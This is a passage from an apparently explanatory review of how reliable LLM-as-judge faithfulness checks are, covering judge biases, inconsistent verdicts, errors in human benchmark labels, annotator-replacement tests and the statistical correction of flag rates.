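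Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, although they mainly studied whether models write less faithfully from false facts. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names and dates, and fictional versions with invented ones. Nine open-weight models turned the facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge then rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts the model was given.

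Texts based on counterfactual facts scored lower than texts based on true ones, but the size of the gap depended on the judge. For the same texts, it was 0.049 points with Kimi K3 and 0.177 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have concluded that the writing models had real trouble with false facts.

The researchers preferred Kimi because it agreed more closely with people. The table gives each judge's weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They had refined the prompt on 540 texts and kept another 108 for a final test.

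| Judge | Kind | 540 tuning texts | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | proprietary | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | proprietary | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | proprietary | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | open-weight | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Claude agreed best with people but was too expensive to run on all of the roughly 102,000 texts. Kimi came close to the proprietary judges, and its agreement with people was much closer to Claude's than to that of DeepSeek, the other open-weight judge. DeepSeek did worst even though the researchers had used it to refine the prompt, and its agreement fell sharply on new texts.

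Even Kimi was more lenient when the facts were true. On the texts that people had also rated, its scores were 0.35 points above the human ones when the facts were true but only 0.16 points above when they were counterfactual. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the 0.049-point penalty, so the penalty may come entirely from the judge. The study therefore suggests that judges are slightly harder on texts with false contexts, but it doesn't show that they often reject such texts outright.

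Telling the judges which facts were invented didn't help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 points and its agreement with people fell, while Kimi's results hardly changed. A better safeguard is to compare the judge with human ratings separately for true and false contexts, because a single agreement figure can't reveal a bias that depends on whether the context is true.

### Texts that leave things out

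Checking every claim in a text shows whether the text is supported, but not whether it leaves out important facts. A summary with only one supported sentence would get a perfect score without any error by the judge, because the judge is asked only about the claims in the summary.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured how much this matters using data from Formula 1 races. For each decision a racing team made, a program could list all the relevant facts, such as the laps on which a driver stopped to change tyres. Six general models explained these decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Another model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. Santillana calculated the share of claims that the data supported, the coverage (the share of relevant facts that the explanation stated correctly) and an F1 score that combines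 the two.

The table gives the results for Portuguese in per cent.

| Model | Supported share | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 88.7 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 48.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.0 | 49.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest share of supported claims but the lowest F1, while Claude had the lowest share and by far the highest F1. Ranking the models by supported share alone would therefore have put the most informative Portuguese explanations last. The reversal was much weaker in the other two languages, where the model with the highest supported share came second on F1.

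When five of the models were prompted to state every fact they could support, their average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%. Feedback did improve accuracy. Santillana returned the contradicted claims and missing facts to GPT-5.4-mini for correction, and the share of its claims that were supported rose from 64% to 88%.

Few documents come with a complete list of relevant facts. A developer can write a short list of essential facts for each test document, or check separately whether an answer does what the user asked, as FACTS Grounding does.

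Judges also make the opposite mistake of reporting an omission as an unsupported claim. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 100 false alarms from each judge and found this to be one of the two most common causes, even though the prompt instructed the judges to check only the claims in the summary. Requiring the judge to quote the faulty words from the summary should help, since an omission leaves no words to quote.

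### Reading too literally

The other common cause of false alarms was a missed deduction, where the judge flagged a claim that followed from the source. Some false alarms came from harmless changes of wording.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found similar literalism in a task that requires inference. They took 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and had five models explain in one sentence what each speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each sentence for faithfulness to the interview, and people rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

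The judge could be too harsh or too generous. In one excerpt, the speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 on the grounds that it added information "not explicitly stated". Another excerpt read "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model explained as describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this explanation full marks, while people gave it 2.22.

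The second case suggests that the judge was influenced by words that the sentence and the excerpt had in common, and wasn't simply strict. Godbole and Jia found the same tendency in other judges.

The study doesn't show how common these errors are, because Han and colleagues looked for the cases with the largest disagreements. People also rated the overall quality of the interpretation, which is broader than faithfulness. The study tested only one judge, a proprietary model, so it doesn't show whether open ones are more literal.

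Users sometimes want a literal reading. A bank might accept only statements that appear explicitly in a contract, while a reader of news summaries expects ordinary inferences. The prompt should therefore specify which inferences count as supported, ideally with a few examples. If it allows none, even a good judge will reject many faithful texts, as Asgari and colleagues found with one of their rubrics.

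### Explanations that fit the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The explanation may be a plausible justification for a verdict that had other causes.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open-weight judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each judge read a document and chose the better of two summaries. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither was better. The researchers then made changes that should not have affected the choice, such as padding one summary with repetition or labelling it as the work of a particular kind of program.

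One study compared three ways of judging summaries. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt also listed criteria such as accuracy and completeness. In the third, called "Proof-Before-Preference", the judge first made notes with quotations. It couldn't change these notes later, and it used them to score the summaries before choosing between them.

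The table shows what happened when the researchers padded one summary. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Way of judging | Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| List of criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

The list of criteria made the problem worse, possibly because the published prompt names the criteria but still puts the verdict before the explanation. In another test, the judges saw false labels and then the true ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases with the simplest method, but in only 5% to 22% when they had to fix their evidence first.

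Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tested no proprietary judges. Their judges were given the source document, but the task was to choose between two summaries. The equivalent remedy for a check against a context is to have the judge quote the relevant passages first and then decide from them, because a person can look up quotations in the document but not a model's reasons.

A hint in the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues truthfully told their judges that the summaries contained errors, GPT-4o found 55% of the errors instead of 51%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 77% to 70%. The proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B also raised more false alarms, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unaffected. Prompts should therefore not suggest a verdict.

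*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports a related fault in benchmarks that compare answers, where a judge's overall verdict often doesn't follow from its scores on the separate criteria. A developer can avoid this by having the judge assess each claim, then calculating the overall verdict with a fixed rule.

People can also exploit a judge's weaknesses deliberately, by adding wording to a text that manipulates the verdict.

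### Favouring the judge's own family

Judges tend to favour answers from related models. In the FACTS study, the judges slightly favoured their own answers even when checking them against a document.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the bias more carefully, but only in choices between two answers. They used four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers.

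The obvious way to measure the bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and the Yi judge unbiased, at −0.4. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers best and Yi's least, so much of that difference reflects quality. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and compared the judges:

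family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

Support is the share of comparisons that a family wins, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives the results in per cent, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
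| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four model families benefited when the judge came from the same family, probably because judges favour text they find easy to predict. Judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

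The bias may be smaller when a judge checks a text against its context than when it chooses between two answers, because checking leaves less room for taste. But even a small bias could change a ranking of models that are only a point or two apart. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being ranked. If that is impossible, researchers can use a panel with an equal number of judges from each family. In this study, the choice of panel changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel.

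### The order of two answers

The order of the answers also strongly influenced the judges in the same study. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Overall, the answer shown first won 77.8% of the time.

Indecision can't explain this. Suppose a judge ignores order and picks answer A with probability p each time. The probability that it picks different winners in two independent attempts is

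p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. A reversal rate above 50% therefore means the position is affecting the judge's answers.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels the effect of position but doubles the number of judgments, and in this study it would have discarded any real preference in more than half of the pairs.

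Order matters much less when a judge checks a text against its context than when it compares two answers, because it usually evaluates only one text. The order of the claims in a list or of the labels in the prompt may still affect the verdicts. A developer can test the effect of label order by listing "unsupported" before "supported" and counting how many verdicts change.

Some judges are barely affected by the order of the answers they compare. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias was much larger, at 0.10 to 0.76, and mostly favoured text with headings and lists over plain prose. The open-weight Llama and the two proprietary Gemini models also preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

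The best combination of remedies in that study raised Claude's agreement with the benchmark labels by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Flash then reached 71.0%, slightly above Claude's 69.5%, at about a fifteenth of the cost. These results mostly come from tasks where the judge chose between answers. When checking a text against its context, one could easily remove the formatting first.

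### Which end of the scale is best

Some judges return a score from 1 to 5 instead of a label. The numbers are arbitrary, so a judge should reach the same conclusion whether 5 or 1 means "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale without changing the criteria. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back, then compared the result with the judge's score on the normal scale.

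Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when nothing has changed, so the researchers also ran the normal version twice:

scale effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

On a set of news summaries, the proprietary GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90.1% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 65.2% of the time when it was reversed, a drop of 24.9 percentage points. The drop was 16.9 points for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, 4.2 for the proprietary GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B. Neither open nor proprietary judges were clearly more robust to the reversal.

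The judges scored these summaries on coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. For six of the seven judges, the effect on consistency was the smallest of the three. The exception was GPT-5.4, where it was 8.7 points. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge depends less on the numbers when it can compare the text with a source.

Scoring in both directions and averaging the results slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but doubled the cost. A developer who needs only a verdict can avoid the problem by asking for "supported" or "unsupported", but the study didn't test such labels, and they could have their own biases.

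### Long contexts and other languages

Long documents make it harder to find the one passage that settles a claim. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an open problem and presents a method for small models such as BERT, an older type that can read only a short text at once. The method splits a long document into pieces, processes each piece and combines the results. It was more accurate than judges based on large language models, and much faster. Newer general models may have closed this gap.

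Splitting a document, as with MiniCheck, can separate passages that support a claim only when read together. If a general model can take in the whole document, it is probably safer to check one claim at a time and ask the model for the relevant passage than to split the document.

Judges can also be less reliable in languages other than English, as most were on HaluCheck's Chinese agent logs. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, Kimi and DeepSeek also rated how natural each text sounded, and were stricter than people by 0.50 and 0.72 points respectively. This gap varied by language, so the researchers advise against giving much weight to small differences between languages.

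A text in a rare language can get a low faithfulness score without being false. The small writing models averaged 4.70 out of 5 for faithfulness in English but only 1.43 in Upper Sorbian. The judge's instructions also penalised texts that were in the wrong language or just copied the list of facts, and small models often made these mistakes. A developer who wants to know how often texts contradict their context should ask the judge about language in a separate question.

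Technical problems can also distort comparisons between languages. In the Formula 1 study, a hosting platform's safety filter blocked 71 of the English requests to two of the models, but only 3 each in Spanish and Portuguese. Researchers should therefore compare languages only on items that got through in every language.

### Different verdicts from identical runs

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this on SummaC, a benchmark for checking summaries against their articles, by having three open-weight judges each assess every summary three times.

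The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. The other columns give balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Alpha | Single run | Majority of three runs | No random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
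| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

A judge's overall accuracy can be stable even when its individual verdicts aren't. DeepSeek's accuracy typically varied by only half a point between runs, although its alpha was well below 0.8. Such a judge is reliable enough to measure a model's average hallucination rate, but not to decide which answers to block, because the same answer might pass for one user and fail for another.

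Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but tripled the cost. Making the model always choose its most probable token reduced accuracy by less than a point, a loss many developers would accept for more consistent verdicts.

This setting doesn't make the verdicts fully repeatable, though. Kim and colleagues used it for all their judges. When they repeated the scoring of the news summaries, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 78% and 98% of the time. The three proprietary judges were between them, at 80% to 90%. This differs from proof checking, where open judges had been less consistent than proprietary ones.

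In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and argue that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. They also warn against relying on agreement rates that don't correct for chance.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

Google published a method for auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

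- Run the judge several times on the same text and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.
- Give each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and have at least two different models assess the same text.

Scoring accuracy separately from style should keep good writing or neat formatting from raising a text's accuracy score. Repeated runs are less useful against bias, because a judge that accepts true statements that aren't in the context will probably accept them every time.

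Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review, but agreement can't reveal errors that the models share, such as accepting added claims that are true but absent from the context.

The comparison with human experts can reveal shared errors if it reports results separately for each kind of text. These kinds should include true additions, false additions, contradictions, fair inferences, and short but faithful texts.

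## How far the human labels can be trusted, and how to validate a judge

Comparing a judge with human experts works only if the experts' labels are right. The best systems on LLM-AggreFact all have a balanced accuracy close to 80%. They may be misjudging about a fifth of the claims, or they may be losing points on claims that are mislabelled or have no clear answer. A developer should look for a better judge if the errors are real, but if the labels are wrong, a higher score may only mean that a judge reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

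### An audit of 1,749 labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels on claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that require facts from several documents) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables). They first removed about 45% of the claims, including those that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", and a few that copied the document almost word for word. The final sample had 1,749 claims, with roughly equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported.

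Checking a difficult claim took about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to find the doubtful labels:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B) judged every claim and explained their verdicts.
2. The researchers kept the claims on which at least one model disagreed with the human label, about 40% of the total.
3. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each dissenting explanation covered the whole claim, matched its verdict and reasoned soundly. This left 344 claims.
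4. Two researchers read each of these claims with the model's explanation. They decided whether the explanation was correct and whether the point was debatable.

They found that, of the 344 claims where a model made a coherent case against the human label, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole sample) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The human label was clearly right for only the other 68, about a fifth of the 344.

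Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and scored the judges again. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in per cent when the prompt contained no examples. It leaves out the four models that helped to find the doubtful labels.

| Judge | Kind | Before | After | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | proprietary | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
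| MiniCheck, 7B | specialised | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | proprietary | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5-32B | open-weight | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama-3.3-70B | open-weight | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | open-weight | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | proprietary | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open-weight | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 | 9 |

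MiniCheck went from leading o1 by 0.7 points to trailing it by 4.2. The case for cheap checkers often rests on ties or similarly small leads, so label errors are a serious problem for it.

The method exaggerates the improvement, though. The researchers looked only at labels that a model had disputed, so their corrections could only bring the labels closer to the models' answers. They also read the model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them. Leaving the four models out of the ranking doesn't fully solve this problem, because o1 comes from the same company as o3-mini and may have similar biases.

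Seo and colleagues warn that the combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels doesn't apply to the original datasets. The true share could be higher, because the filter had already removed many unclear claims and nobody checked the labels that all four models accepted. It could be lower, because most of the doubtful labels were "unsupported", a label that is much rarer in LLM-AggreFact than in the audited sample.

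The effect was largest for the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN. The audit began with 47 summaries labelled supported and 47 labelled unsupported, and ended with 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous. At least roughly a third of the original "unsupported" labels must therefore have been wrong, and a judge that made no mistakes would have been scored as missing those summaries. Wrong labels probably explain part of the low catch rates of decision models on this dataset. They can't explain all of it, since Hobbs and Hinson found that many of the errors their system caught there were real, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

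### What nine examples in the prompt did

Seo and colleagues also tested the general models with nine worked examples in the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Scores on the corrected labels rose for eleven of the twelve models. The best model, o1, rose from 85.4% to 88.7%, GPT-4o from 83.3% to 87.3%, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B from 78.1% to 84.8%, which put it ahead of MiniCheck. The choice of examples made little difference, as GPT-4o scored between 86.4% and 87.4% with four other sets.

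The examples may not account for all of this gain, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples allowed claims that the document strongly implied, while the prompt with examples told the model to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. As a result, the share of ambiguous claims that GPT-4o accepted fell from 85% to 62%. Either way, a developer can get most of this benefit by using a longer prompt.

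### Claims on which people disagree

In 38% of the 159 ambiguous claims, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the claim had a full name. In 30%, the wording had more than one reasonable meaning. For example, one claim stated that a betting company had apologised for a tweet, when its spokesperson had said the tweet was a joke and no offence was meant. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as which sound the Spanish letter ñ represents, and 10% depended on rounding.

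Even the researchers' initial agreement was only 52.4%, although they were looking at the hardest fifth of the sample. People agree more on ordinary material, with a kappa of 0.81 in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. But *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28 on ChaosNLI, a dataset built to study differences of opinion about entailment.

A benchmark with two labels has to put every borderline claim on one side, and each dataset does this in its own way. (FaithBench avoids this with its "questionable" label.) A judge can then score higher by treating borderline claims the way the dataset does. On the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck matched the original labels more often than any other judge, with a macro-F1 of 30.9% against 9.4% for o1. This explains part of its high rank before the correction. The strong models also disagreed more with each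 other on these claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

### ExpertQA and the 80% ceiling

ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions set by specialists, shows the clearest ceiling on scores. The five leading systems on LLM-AggreFact all score about 60% on it. GauntletScore does too, as does its frontier model when tested alone on a sample. Such different judges are unlikely to have almost the same ability, and their scores differ much more on most other datasets.

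The audit suggests that the labels are a large part of the problem. It covered 100 ExpertQA claims, 50 originally labelled supported and 50 unsupported. After the audit, 57 were supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous. If only claims first labelled unsupported were relabelled, and a perfect judge accepted the ambiguous ones, then under the old labels it would have a keep rate of 100%, a catch rate of 58% (29 ÷ 50) and a balanced accuracy of 79%. The labels alone would lower its score by 21 points, about half the gap between a perfect score and 60%.

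Unclear claims may account for much of the rest. In a separate test of the filter, Seo and colleagues found that it rejected 63 of 100 ExpertQA claims, including "It can improve the driver's visibility, safety, and parking ability". The filter was given only the claim, so it may have rejected some claims that the document would have made clear. On the 86 ExpertQA claims that remained after both the filter and the audit, o1 had a macro-F1 of 83.8% and MiniCheck 78.8%, close to their scores on the whole corrected collection. ExpertQA therefore seems no harder than the other datasets once its claims are clear and its labels are right.

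There is also good evidence that the judges themselves have limits. Even with corrected labels and examples in the prompt, no model in the audit reached 90%. Of the errors the researchers confirmed as the models' own, 47% came from missing a detail of the claim and 37% from misreading the evidence. MiniCheck trailed o1 by more than 15 points on CoverBench and more than 10 on Hover, where claims often take several steps to check, but by only about 4 on the claims from LLM-AggreFact. Training on multi-step examples reduced this weakness. Seo and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on an older entailment dataset and another on the same dataset plus 25,200 invented multi-step examples. The added examples raised macro-F1 from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench and from 75.6% to 81.0% on Hover.

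In the test by Liu and colleagues, Decider missed many of the answers in which annotators had marked a single error. Most of the single-error labels were probably right, since GPT-6 Sol rejected 91% of all the answers that had one.

Correcting the labels removed 10 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 24-point shortfall from a perfect score, and 13 of o1's 27. Allowing for the method's bias towards the models, bad labels and unclear claims probably explain a large minority of the shortfall on most datasets, and most of it on ExpertQA. Label errors could easily account for a lead of one or two points on the leaderboard.

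### Comparing a judge with each person in turn

If people disagree with each other, a judge can't be expected to agree with all of them. A fairer standard is whether it agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test, which they presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference. It works as follows:

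1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts, and so does the judge.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna. For each text, the researcher counts how many of the other people agree with the judge and how many agree with Anna.
3. The judge scores a point if at least as many agree with it as with Anna. Anna scores a point if at least as many agree with her as with the judge, so a tie gives both a point.
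4. A t-test shows whether the judge's share of points is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are casual online workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

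Suppose that on 100 texts the others agree more with Anna on 12, more with the judge on 7, and equally with both on 81. Anna then has 93 points and the judge 88, a difference of 0.05 per text with a standard error of about 0.044. The test statistic is

t = (0.05 − ε) ÷ 0.044

With an allowance of 0.2, t is about −3.4, and the judge counts as beating Anna even though she did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.1, t is about −1.1, which is not significant. The result can depend on ε, so researchers should choose it before they see the data.

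Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, eight of them text-only. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of the eight, GPT-4o-mini on five, Gemini 1.5 Pro on four, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama-3.1 on three each, and the open-weight Mistral-7B on one. The proprietary models did better overall, but both open models were small, so the difference could be due to size rather than openness.

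A judge that accepts every text can pass a validation test when nearly all the texts are good. In the SummEval dataset, three experts rated how consistent each summary was with its article, and 89% of the ratings were 5 out of 5. Mistral-7B was the only model to pass on consistency, although it gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries and its ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.10). GPT-4o failed, although its correlation was 0.62. Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to weight each text more heavily the rarer its majority label is, so that the few bad texts count as much as the many good ones.

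Omar and colleagues' newer version doesn't require the same people to label every text. It replaces one of three human labels on each text with the judge's, and the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. The open-weight Gemma-3-12B passed on 8 of 17, as many as the proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra. But on SummEval, every open model reduced agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 0.60 to 0.65.

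Passing the test by Omar and colleagues shows that a judge can stand in for one more annotator, but not that the annotators are right. They note that the test can't detect errors that the annotators and the judge share. They also advise against using it when agreement among the annotators is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass if agreement is very low.

### Validating a judge on one's own texts

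Since results depend so much on the dataset, a developer should test a judge on the texts it will actually check. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as supported, with rulings on inference, common knowledge, rounding and incomplete names.
2. Draw a sample of real texts that contains enough unsupported claims.
3. Have two people label it independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should mark unclear claims as such and then discuss their disagreements. Report their kappa, and the judge's scores with and without the unclear claims.
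4. Calculate the keep rate and the catch rate, each with an interval.
5. Save the exact model version, prompt and threshold. Retest when any of them changes, and also when the texts change, for instance because a new model writes them.

The labellers should know the subject. According to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers who use SummEval rely only on its expert ratings, although it also has ratings from online workers. The developer should set the threshold on one set of claims and measure the rates on another, for the same reason as with a cascade. With a third labeller, the developer can also run the alternative annotator test.

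Finding enough unsupported claims takes the most work. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample needs 1,000 claims to include about 50 unsupported ones, and 8,000 to include about 400. At four minutes a claim, labelling 8,000 claims would take each labeller more than 500 hours.

Labels on the claims a judge rejects can't be used to estimate how many unsupported claims it accepts, so some accepted claims must be labelled too. Suppose a judge, like Hobbs and Hinson's Reader A, catches 67.8% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10.5% of supported ones. Among 400 claims it rejects, about 101 would be unsupported, but among 400 it accepts, only about 7 would be. With so few, the estimated catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 82%. It is better to have a different, stricter judge look for doubtful claims among the accepted ones, and to label more of those. Each label must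 then be weighted by the number of claims it represents.

### How precise a catch rate is

If a judge catches a share p of n unsupported claims, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Unsupported claims in the sample | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 68% | 55% to 81% |
| 400 | 272 | 68% | 63% to 73% |

If a judge caught 68% of 50 unsupported claims, a developer couldn't rule out that it was as strict as Reader C, which caught 79.5%. The same rate on 400 claims would be enough to rule that out. The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better. Neither interval accounts for wrong labels.

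### Correcting the flag rate

Once both rates are known, a developer can estimate how many texts are really bad from the share that the judge flags. The earlier formula for the measured share already links the two. If the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the keep rate, and u is again the true share of unsupported texts, it reads

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × u

Solving for u gives

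u = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, Reader A flagged 13.4%. With its catch rate of 67.8% and false-alarm rate of 10.5%,

u = (0.134 − 0.105) ÷ (0.678 − 0.105) = 0.029 ÷ 0.573 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, well under half of the flag rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It dates from 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both rates.

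### When the correction fails

The correction is fragile when bad texts are rare, because it depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer measured the 10.5% false-alarm rate on 400 supported texts. Its interval is 7.5% to 13.5%, and across that range the corrected rate runs from almost 10% down to slightly below zero. With 4,000 supported texts, the corrected rate runs from about 3.5% to 6.6%. An error in the catch rate matters less, since the corrected rate would still be between 4% and 7% even if the true catch rate were 55% or 81%. To measure a low hallucination rate, a developer therefore needs to label many supported texts as well as bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing the labelling between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible.

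Errors in the measured rates matter more when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that their effect grows in proportion to 1 ÷ J. At J = 0, the judge flags good and bad texts equally often and the formula is undefined. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case when it derives the estimator's margin of error, and also assumes that the labelled texts are separate from those whose rate the researcher wants to estimate.

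The correction also fails if the judge's rates were different on the labelled texts, and this can create false differences between models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, but the judge dislikes one model's style and wrongly flags 14% of its good texts instead of 10.5%. It will flag 16.7% of that model's texts. With the rates measured on the other model, the correction gives

(0.167 − 0.105) ÷ 0.573 ≈ 0.11

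so the model seems to hallucinate about twice as often as it does. The raw flag rates, 16.7% and 13.4%, would have been less misleading. The remedy is to label a separate sample for each model.

The formula corrects only for the judge's disagreements with the human labels. If annotators marked fair inferences as unsupported, as they may have done in AggreFact-CNN, the corrected rate will also count those inferences as hallucinations.
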